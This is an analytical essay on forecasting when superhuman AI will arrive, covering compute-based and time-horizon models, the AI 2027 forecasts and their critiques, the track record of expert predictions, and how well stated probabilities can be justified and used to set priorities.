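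Algorithms have since improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. Over six years, that reduces the requirement about 500-fold, compared with about fivefold if it halves every two and a half years. Short-term forecasts have also been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Cotra co-founded, reports that a mid-January forecast of how METR's time horizon would grow during 2026 already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

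The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, reviews the method's earlier history in *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 1988 Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The group thinks this is a surprisingly good record compared with what other people were predicting at the time. But only Moravec's first date has passed, and human-level AI had not arrived by then.

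### When AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's calculation assumes that people improve algorithms at a steady rate. If AI takes over part of that work, progress may speed up before anyone builds AGI. In 2023 Davidson built a model of this speedup, often called the takeoff model. It estimates the computation AGI needs as Cotra did, but divides software and hardware research into many tasks. As training runs get larger, AI can do more of these tasks, and the extra research makes the next system more capable. A central input is the gap in effective computation between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's median estimate of the time needed to cross that gap was about three years.

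A simple version of the feedback shows what decides whether progress accelerates. If A is the efficiency of AI software and R is the amount of research, then the growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, R grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same computers do more research. The growth rate is then c · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, as in Roodman's equation for world output. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer, and the process slows down even though no human is holding it back.

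The takeoff model gave a date of 2040 for AGI with the inputs Davidson chose. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing and algorithms move this date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median inputs. Many of these models are based on the same earlier model and use the same data on computing, so their agreement on roughly the 2030s is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

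### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. With the story, the project published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it was long enough for AI to do a programmer's whole job.

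That version could make the time horizon grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

This means the forecast hardly depends on how capable today's AI is. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. The accelerating curve reaches that in 27 months if it starts from one hour, and in 36 months if it starts from one second. Starting with an AI 3,600 times less capable by this measure would therefore delay the date by only nine months. With a constant doubling time of four months, the delay would be almost four years.

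titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, made this curve a main target. The critic, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, thought that neither the authors' arguments nor the data justified it. In his view, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a good fit with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. Lifland's team had updated the model on 8 June, while titotal was finishing the critique, but he wrote that most of his objections still stood.

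The argument for the curve is that AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the trend must accelerate before such AI arrives. But this doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun, or that each doubling takes 10% less time. The argument also assumes that such AI will arrive, which is reasonable when estimating a date but can't help answer whether it will arrive at all.

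Lifland accepted that the model was imperfect but thought it the least bad one available. Publishing it let readers see where the dates came from and people like titotal find mistakes. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal for the substance of his critique but argues that in several places he demands too close a fit with past data. That is partly fair, because a forecasting model needn't reproduce every point on an old graph. But it doesn't answer the objection about the starting point, which is a fault in how the model behaves, whatever the data. Even a sympathetic reader could reject the curve for that reason. *The practical value of flawed models* comes from someone who had earlier run the code with the chance of faster-than-exponential growth set to about zero.

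A model can also be the least bad one available and still not deserve much trust. In the 1960s, Paul Samuelson's economics textbook projected that the Soviet economy might overtake America's before the end of the century. Readers would have done better to admit they didn't know than to trust the projection. The same could be true of a forecast of superhuman AI, especially if people remember the date without the assumptions behind it.

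### What the authors changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the old version gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the time horizon accelerated and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new one gave December 2031, about five years later than the earlier of those dates. The project attributed about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. The old model had not accounted for software research getting harder. It had also overestimated how much future AI systems would speed up research before they reached the level of a superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. Updated estimates of other inputs, slower growth in computing and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about a year each.

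一色 (2026), in the Japanese trade-press article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the delay to physical obstacles such as power shortages and slow construction of data centres. According to the project, these obstacles were a minor cause. Most of the delay came from correcting and rethinking the model, and little came from new observations of AI.

The new model has three stages:

| Stage | Where it ends | Main inputs |
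|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Automated Coder: AI can replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Growth in computing power and staff; the time horizon required; whether successive doublings get easier |
| Automating research | Superhuman AI Researcher: AI can replace the human researchers too | How much automated coding speeds up research; computing power for experiments; AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing and learning from experiments |
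| Self-improvement | Artificial superintelligence | How fast research taste improves; how fast new ideas get harder to find |

The project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. That is well beyond the threshold for superhuman AI. A slightly earlier milestone, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is closer to that threshold. The model mainly calculates how well AI does AI research, and the project describes its conversion of this into general ability as very rough. The model's dates for superhuman AI are therefore less reliable than its dates for automated coding.

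The third stage also became slower. In the old model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, better research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, though growth in computing power and other improvements could still shorten the doublings. They get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations they shorten at least as sharply as in the old model. The 2027 scenario was a typical result in the old model and is one of the less likely results in the new one, though not an outlier.

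The new model still lets the time horizon grow faster than exponentially, although users can turn this off. When Kokotajlo switched to plain exponential growth and left his other inputs unchanged, the date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that the input controlling this acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Both findings support titotal's criticism on this point.

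### The forecasts of 2026

Over the following year, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he cut the time horizon he thought it would need from three years to one. With the horizon doubling every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

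By August the project's forecasters were less satisfied with relying on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would be enough and people disagree about the shape of the curve. They added two alternatives. Their preferred one starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and extrapolates the doubling of uplift minus one. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, four doublings would take the extra 0.5 to 8 and make them nine times as fast. Uplift is closer to the input the model requires because it measures AI's effect on actual work, but companies have published little reliable data on it.

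The other alternative extrapolates AI companies' revenue. In December the project had noted that revenue of $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is close to today's entire world output, so either the trend must break or AI must take over most of the economy. The project admits that there is something silly about the method, since every earlier fast-growing technology business eventually levelled off.

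The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They all now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

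| Forecast made | Whose forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 (median) |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2032 (median) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 |

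This revision is better grounded than the one from December 2025 because it responds to new evidence from inside a leading company. But the evidence is one estimate about one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 instead of 2. With that range, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4, and at the low end AI would hardly be speeding up research. The authors published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

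The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He also asks why it took METR's report to persuade them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

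The condition about slowdowns makes the forecast an estimate of how soon companies could build the technology if they didn't slow down, not of when they will build it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed some training in the autumn of 2026. Pauses of a few weeks would hardly affect a forecast for 2027, but an international agreement or a year's delay would.

### Judgement in the inputs

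A model's greatest advantage over bare judgement is that other people can examine its parts. When the median date in an AI Impacts survey moves by 13 years, nobody can say how much of the change came from each reason. The AI Futures Project used a model, so it could divide a five-year change among its causes, and it found a bug while doing so. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test influential models adversarially, as they do with climate models, and titotal did some of this testing in his spare time.

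But someone still has to choose the inputs. METR counts 33 in the AI Futures Model, and the project says that only some are based on data, while the rest are intuitive guesses. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters did. The two groups disagreed even though they had worked on the same forecast and could examine the same method.

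METR's alternative has 8 inputs and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032. With fewer inputs, modelers have less to get wrong and less room to adjust a model until it gives the answer they want, but they also leave out more of what might matter.

Forecasters also use judgement to adjust the model's results. In December 2025, the new model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding with Lifland's inputs. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and moved the date by which automated coding had a 90% chance of arriving from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model, moving its date from December 2028 to 2030, and the later corrections suggest he was right. Kokotajlo kept the new model's median but made both very early and very late dates more likely. These adjustments are sensible, but they mean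 that the published forecasts depend partly on the intuitions that the model was supposed to make explicit.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts, so nobody can yet test these models in the most direct way, by comparing many past forecasts with what happened. The November forecast should be one of the first that people can check. By January 2028 they will know whether an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, unless AI companies slow down substantially before then. The forecast assumes no such slowdown, so nobody could score it if one happened.

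## Whether the probabilities are justified

A forecaster who uses a model can at least show which assumptions produced the forecast. Many of the probabilities people quote come with no explanation of how they were reached, so readers can't tell whether they were calculated or guessed.

### Where "above 15%" comes from

Gloor writes that machines have a decent chance of surpassing human intelligence this century, "above 15% likelihood even under highly conservative assumptions". He doesn't say what the conservative assumptions are, or why they lead to 15% instead of 5% or 40%.

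Gloor gives reasons to take the possibility seriously. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median answer of the most-cited AI researchers was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. The average answers were later, 2034 and 2072, because some people named very distant years. Gloor notes that many of these forecasts assume no major disruption to civilisation, and he concedes that experts may lean towards early dates. He adds that copying a brain onto a computer might work if ordinary AI research stalls. These points make a figure as low as 0.1% hard to defend, but they don't lead to 15% in particular.

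One can easily construct a calculation that does. The same researchers thought human-level AI was about 90% likely by 2070, so we can assume it is 90% likely by 2100 if nothing disrupts science. If we halve that in case they were too optimistic, multiply by 70% for the chance that no disruption occurs, and halve it again for the chance that machines then surpass people before the century ends, we get about 16%. More generous guesses for the same three factors (80%, 90% and 90%) give 58%, and harsher ones (20%, 50% and 30%) give under 3%. Someone could defend any of these guesses, so "highly conservative" means little until Gloor says which assumptions he has in mind.

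Later work mostly suggests that Gloor's figure was too low. The experts and the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Davidson's calculation from AI's long record of failure gave 5% to 35%, but he deliberately left out most of the evidence. Gloor's figure may therefore be reasonable, even though his readers could not check it.

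Vinding objects that Müller and Bostrom's poll asked when machines could carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, whereas Gloor's argument requires machines with virtually all human cognitive abilities. Vinding also points out that the meaning of "most human professions" changes over time. Two centuries ago almost everyone farmed, but in developed countries only a couple of percent of workers do now. As machines take over existing jobs, people move into work that machines can't do or that customers want a person to do. Machines might therefore be able to do most of the professions of 2016 but not most of those of 2080.

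Vinding is right about the wording, but the poll also included a question closer to Gloor's, about how soon after human-level AI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance that this would happen within thirty years. Combined with their 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, this implies roughly a 25% chance of such a machine by 2080. A one-in-five chance of a major disruption would lower that to 20%, which is still above 15%. This evidence is weak because it comes from 29 people and still concerns professions, but readers can check and dispute each step.

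### What a reader needs to know

An explained probability has a definition of the event, a date, the conditions under which the estimate holds, the method that produced it, and the evidence that would change it. The panel's 80% supplies more of these than Gloor's 15% does:

| | Gloor: "above 15%" | Forecasting Research Institute: 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Machines surpass human intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals in many environments | A system beats strong professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost |
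| Date | This century | Before 2100 |
| Conditions | "Highly conservative assumptions", not listed | None, but most of the panel must agree that the system exists |
| Method | Not given | Median of the panelists' own estimates |
| Evidence that would change it | Not given | Not given, but the panel can answer again |

Forecasters often don't say what evidence would lower their estimates. Gloor says that if AI progress slowed for a long time and then sped up again, superintelligence could arrive with little warning. That may be true, but it suggests that even a long slowdown is no reason for reassurance. Vinding replies that a consistent lack of progress should count as at least weak evidence against prioritising AI safety, and he warns against making the case for prioritising it unfalsifiable. Davidson's formula avoids this problem because every year without AGI lowers the estimate by a definite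 amount, even if a small one.

The panel still relies on experts' opinions, which is a good method if people who forecast AI tend to be right.

### The record of public predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a database of 257 statements about the future of AI made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Different experts' predictions were often fifty years apart. About a third of the dated predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 whose dates had passed showed a similar pattern.

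They also tested the popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. It seems to be wrong, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor, because people develop good judgement mainly when they soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish problems that need only more work from those that need a new insight. A manager can estimate how long a familiar kind of project will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Forecasters who assume AI needs only more work should explain why it needs no new insight, and many don't.

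Their most striking result was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this came from a misread spreadsheet. One column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated that entry as a label for experts, which put Kurzweil and Moravec in both groups. They agreed that it was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

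| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. AGI researchers are the most optimistic, perhaps because they know more or because optimists choose that field.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the database, with 65 predictions. Six from before 1980 gave unusually early dates, but the rest put human-level AI about equally far ahead whether they were made before or after 2000. Public statements gave dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys of similar people did, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people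 as made those six predictions, and most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The field's reputation for promising AI within twenty years therefore comes partly from its most outspoken members.

Forecasters can reasonably keep predicting that AI is twenty years away. If the chance of success were 3.4% every year, twenty years would be the correct median forecast in every year until AI arrived. But the chance of no success between the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 and 2012 would then be only about 14%, so the long wait is some evidence that the yearly chance was lower.

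Armstrong and two co-authors concluded from the case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. This is a reason to prefer a date from a model to one given without a model, though many of the model's inputs still come from judgement.

### Forecasts that have come due

Better evidence comes from forecasts with exact questions and short deadlines. The persuasion tournament of 2022 included many of these alongside its questions about 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports. On AI, though,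 both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened by the summer of 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

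The experts did better on all four. But anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would probably have been wrong about all of them, so these are not four independent mistakes.

The institute's newer panel has made a similar error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. When the institute published this in February 2026, it said that results since the survey, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

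In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest time horizon that any AI system would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began. During the survey, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. If horizons at 80% are still about a fifth as long as those at 50%, its horizon at 80% was about 3.2 hours or more. AI systems may therefore have been close to the December forecast by May.

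Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The median was fairly close for tests of computer use and fixing software bugs, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Some people who explained their Cybench forecasts had relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in past scores.

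Public predictions of human-level AI have so far tended to be too early, while forecasts of AI test scores have tended to be about right or too low. Both can happen because a test measures only part of the ability it is supposed to represent. AI can pass the test sooner than people expect and still take longer than they expect to acquire the ability. So underestimates of test scores don't by themselves justify moving every predicted date for superhuman AI earlier.

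### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

A forecaster's record is useful only if the new question resembles the old ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the extreme example of a forecaster who has been very accurate about elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Her record on elections is no reason to believe that prediction.

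Superhuman AI is closer to the questions that forecasters have practised on. Someone who predicts next year's test scores well probably understands something about AI progress, and superhuman AI would result from more of that progress. But a one-year forecast doesn't test whether the forecaster knows which abilities will take longest or how governments will respond. It's also too short to expose errors that compound. If someone thinks time horizons double every four months when they really double every five, her forecast will be about 1.5 times too high after one year, which is within METR's margin of error, but 64 times too high after ten years.

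The institute ran the persuasion tournament partly to find out whether people's short-term accuracy is related to their long-term forecasts. Too few AI questions have resolved to answer this. Even if there were a relation, it would show only which long-term views accurate forecasters hold, not whether those views are correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's score barely reflects overestimates of small probabilities. In their example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a figure below 1%. She might give a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance, which is ten thousand times too high. So few events are that unlikely, and the penalty for each such mistake is so small, that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better Brier score.

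This problem matters much less for forecasts of superhuman AI, which are rarely so close to zero. Suppose each event in a series has a true chance of 40%, and one forecaster says 40% while another says 60%. After about 65 independent events, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead. It is easy to write 65 questions about AI but harder to make them independent, since one year of fast progress could decide many of them at once.

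### Induction, deduction and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such estimates as research, or to companies using them. But a government that bans the release of open AI models burdens people who may not share its fears, so it owes them a justification. They think a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic.

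One way to justify a probability is induction, which means reasoning from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of many similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI, they argue, there is no such set of similar cases. We can't infer from past animal extinctions or industrial accidents whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

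When an event has no past cases, forecasters can sometimes deduce its probability from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can calculate how often one that large should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor think no comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics.

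The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about it are more likely to take up forecasting.

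The argument about induction is weaker when applied to arrival dates. Forecasters can draw on seventy years of AI research, records of other ambitious technologies and several years of measured progress. They still have to choose which past cases are relevant, and that choice affects the result. Davidson's formula gives a probability of arrival by 2100 of between 6% and 51%, depending on the starting estimate. This range is wide, but much narrower than the range of estimates for extinction.

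Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about deduction apply almost unchanged to forecasts of superhuman AI. They specifically criticise forecasts that assume AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Cotra's smallest and largest anchors for the computation required differ by 17 orders of magnitude, and there is no theory for deciding which is closer to the truth.

People's judgements about arrival also vary much less than those about extinction. The two sides of the institute's adversarial collaboration gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that differed by a factor of about 170, yet both thought AI close to superhuman was likely by then. They could both be wrong, and the tournament's two groups agreed less about arrival by 2050 than by 2100. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, note that definitions explain only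 some of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Forecasters have a reasonable basis for estimating the probability that superhuman AI will arrive this century, though not for giving a precise figure. Estimates for a particular decade are much less justified, because they depend on choices about trends, thresholds and reference classes that forecasters can't yet test.

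Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting AI milestones is more achievable than forecasting extinction, and they think skill at forecasting one milestone could carry over to the next, but they see a problem with how milestones are defined. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question counted a machine as equal to humans if it did well enough on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They accepted the 96%, and say that if they took parity to mean AGI, they would agree that managing the transition should be a global priority. But they thought the forecast had little relevance to policy, since exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers. Metaculus's two AGI questions have a similar weakness.

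### Why the estimates vary so much

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why answers about human extinction can differ by many orders of magnitude. Some of his reasons apply to arrival dates too, but others are specific to very small probabilities.

titotal starts with made-up numbers, which he thinks are unavoidable in this field, and with data that look more useful than they are. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often such attacks occur. He extends this relationship to the whole human population and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. He advises readers not to take this seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and he extrapolates across seven more. METR's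 trend looks better by this standard. Since GPT-4, the longest time horizon has grown more than 250-fold, and reaching a working month would take only about another tenfold increase. But nobody knows how far beyond that superhuman AI is.

Probabilities of extinction are also hard to estimate because they have no obvious natural bounds. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is less than 20 billion, but a probability of extinction could be one in ten or one in a billion. Estimates of the probability of superhuman AI this century mostly lie between a few percent and near-certainty, so people have less room to be wrong by a factor of a million.

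titotal also describes a false kind of humility. Asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have an enormous eruption in the next fifty years, his imaginary friend Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and says 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's figure is roughly 700 times too high. Gloor's reasoning has something in common with Ed's. He argues that nobody has good grounds for great confidence that both software research and brain emulation will fail. Unlike Ed, he has evidence that the event is plausible, but a lack of confidence that something won't happen still doesn't determine how likely it is.

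Forecasts with many steps tend to err in the other direction, giving probabilities that are too low. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied them to get about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones, so the later chances should have been higher. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the result is 16%.

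Some forecasts of advanced AI use the same method. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiply the chances of ten conditions, such as cheap robots, enough chips and no war that derails progress, and get 0.4%. Their average for each step is about 58%, and if it were 80%, the result would be 11%. They try to estimate each chance on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, which is the right way to avoid Silver's mistake. But small errors in the same direction on ten steps can still change the result greatly.

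People's estimates also influence one another. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses that the existential risk is 5%. Others start from that figure, and 5% eventually becomes the moderate position, though people might have accepted 0.1% just as widely if the thinker had said that first. Dates for superhuman AI could spread in the same way. titotal thinks the estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they confuse people more than they inform them.

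### What stated numbers are good for

Anyone who decides how much to prepare for superhuman AI relies on some idea of how likely it is, even if they refuse to give a number. A government that spends nothing on preparation is acting as if the chance is small or preparation is useless. Giving the estimate in words can make it ambiguous. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer reported that 23 NATO officers gave figures that differed by tens of percentage points for the same phrase, such as "probable" or "little chance".

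Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on unstated probabilities. They write that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A commenter on their essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

People can also score a forecast afterwards if it gives a number. In late January 2022, President Biden was calling a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", which is too vague to score. The Metaculus forecast was 45% at the time and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, so the Brier scores for the two forecasts were 0.30 and 0.09, where lower is better.

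This is a good argument for stating a number, but it doesn't make the number reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to a government imposing costs based on numbers that nobody can justify. Scoring forecasts of superhuman AI won't help until the outcomes of some are known. A person who writes 37% but would as readily have written 20% or 60% gives readers a false impression of precision.

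### Ranges, belief and plausibility

One solution is to give a range of probabilities instead of a single one, which some philosophers and statisticians call imprecise probability. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if people build superhuman AI by 2050. Someone whose range is 20% to 60% would buy the ticket for less than 20 cents, sell it for more than 60 cents, and decline to trade at prices in between. A range shows how unsure someone is, but both ends need as much justification as a single figure would. Ranges are also hard to score. A range from 1% to 99% is compatible with almost anything that happens, so the reader learns almost nothing from it.

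Lohn (2026) wrote the brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. He proposes measuring evidence and ignorance separately. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

The reader knows that one side in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides certainly have no star, which leaves four that could, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The two figures differ by 3/6 because nobody has seen three of the sides. Lohn bases the probability on only the three visible sides, one of which has a star, and gets 1/3. Someone who thought each hidden side was as likely as not to have a star would say 5/12. So people who have seen the same sides can disagree about the probability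 if they make different assumptions about the hidden ones.

Lohn writes opinions like these as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so ignorance doesn't affect the result. A panelist's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 could therefore come from 0.8, 0.2 and 0, if she thinks she has all the relevant evidence, or from 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95, if she thinks she has hardly any. Lohn recommends that, in addition to asking experts for a probability, we ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

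These questions would help with forecasts of superhuman AI, because two people who both say 80% may differ greatly in how easily new evidence would change their minds. But experts would have to invent the answers, much as they now invent probabilities. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and he admits that his method still tries to quantify the unknowable and may be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

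Combining several experts' answers is also difficult. Lohn considers two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of an AI catastrophe and put the rest of their certainty on there being none. Because most of their evidence is against a catastrophe, two standard rules for combining independent evidence both lower the Belief in one, to about 4% and 3%. The first rule also gives a Plausibility of 4%, but the second counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn says no rule is always right, so an analyst would have to decide whether the experts disagree because they know different things or because neither knows enough.

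## From a probability to a priority

A probability alone doesn't settle what anyone should do, however good the evidence for it is. Astronomers are almost certain that the Sun will one day make Earth too hot for life, but no government is preparing for it, because it is about a billion years away. Homeowners insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year, because a fire could ruin them and insurance is cheap. To decide whether superhuman AI should be a priority, people also need to know what is at stake, how much extra work would help, how many others are already working on it, and what else they could do with the same time and money.

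### A formula for priorities

A simple product combines most of these:

V = P × S × D

V is the value of an extra piece of work, P is the chance that superhuman AI arrives while the work still has an effect, and S is the stakes, or how much better it would be for the arrival to go well than badly. D is the fraction of S that the extra work secures on average. It depends on how many people already work on the problem, since the first researchers usually take the most promising questions. A common rough assumption is that D is inversely proportional to the existing effort, so a million dollars does a tenth as much good in a field that already has ten times the funding. For the work to be a priority, V has to exceed the value of the best alternative.

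Suppose, for illustration, that S is worth a billion lives and that an extra $1 million secures one part in 50,000 of it. Someone who sets P at 99%, because they think superhuman AI will surely come eventually, gets a value of 19,800 lives. But if the work will be out of date in 20 years, and superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving by then, the value is 2,000 lives. The first estimate is about ten times higher because it includes arrivals centuries from now, which the work can't influence.

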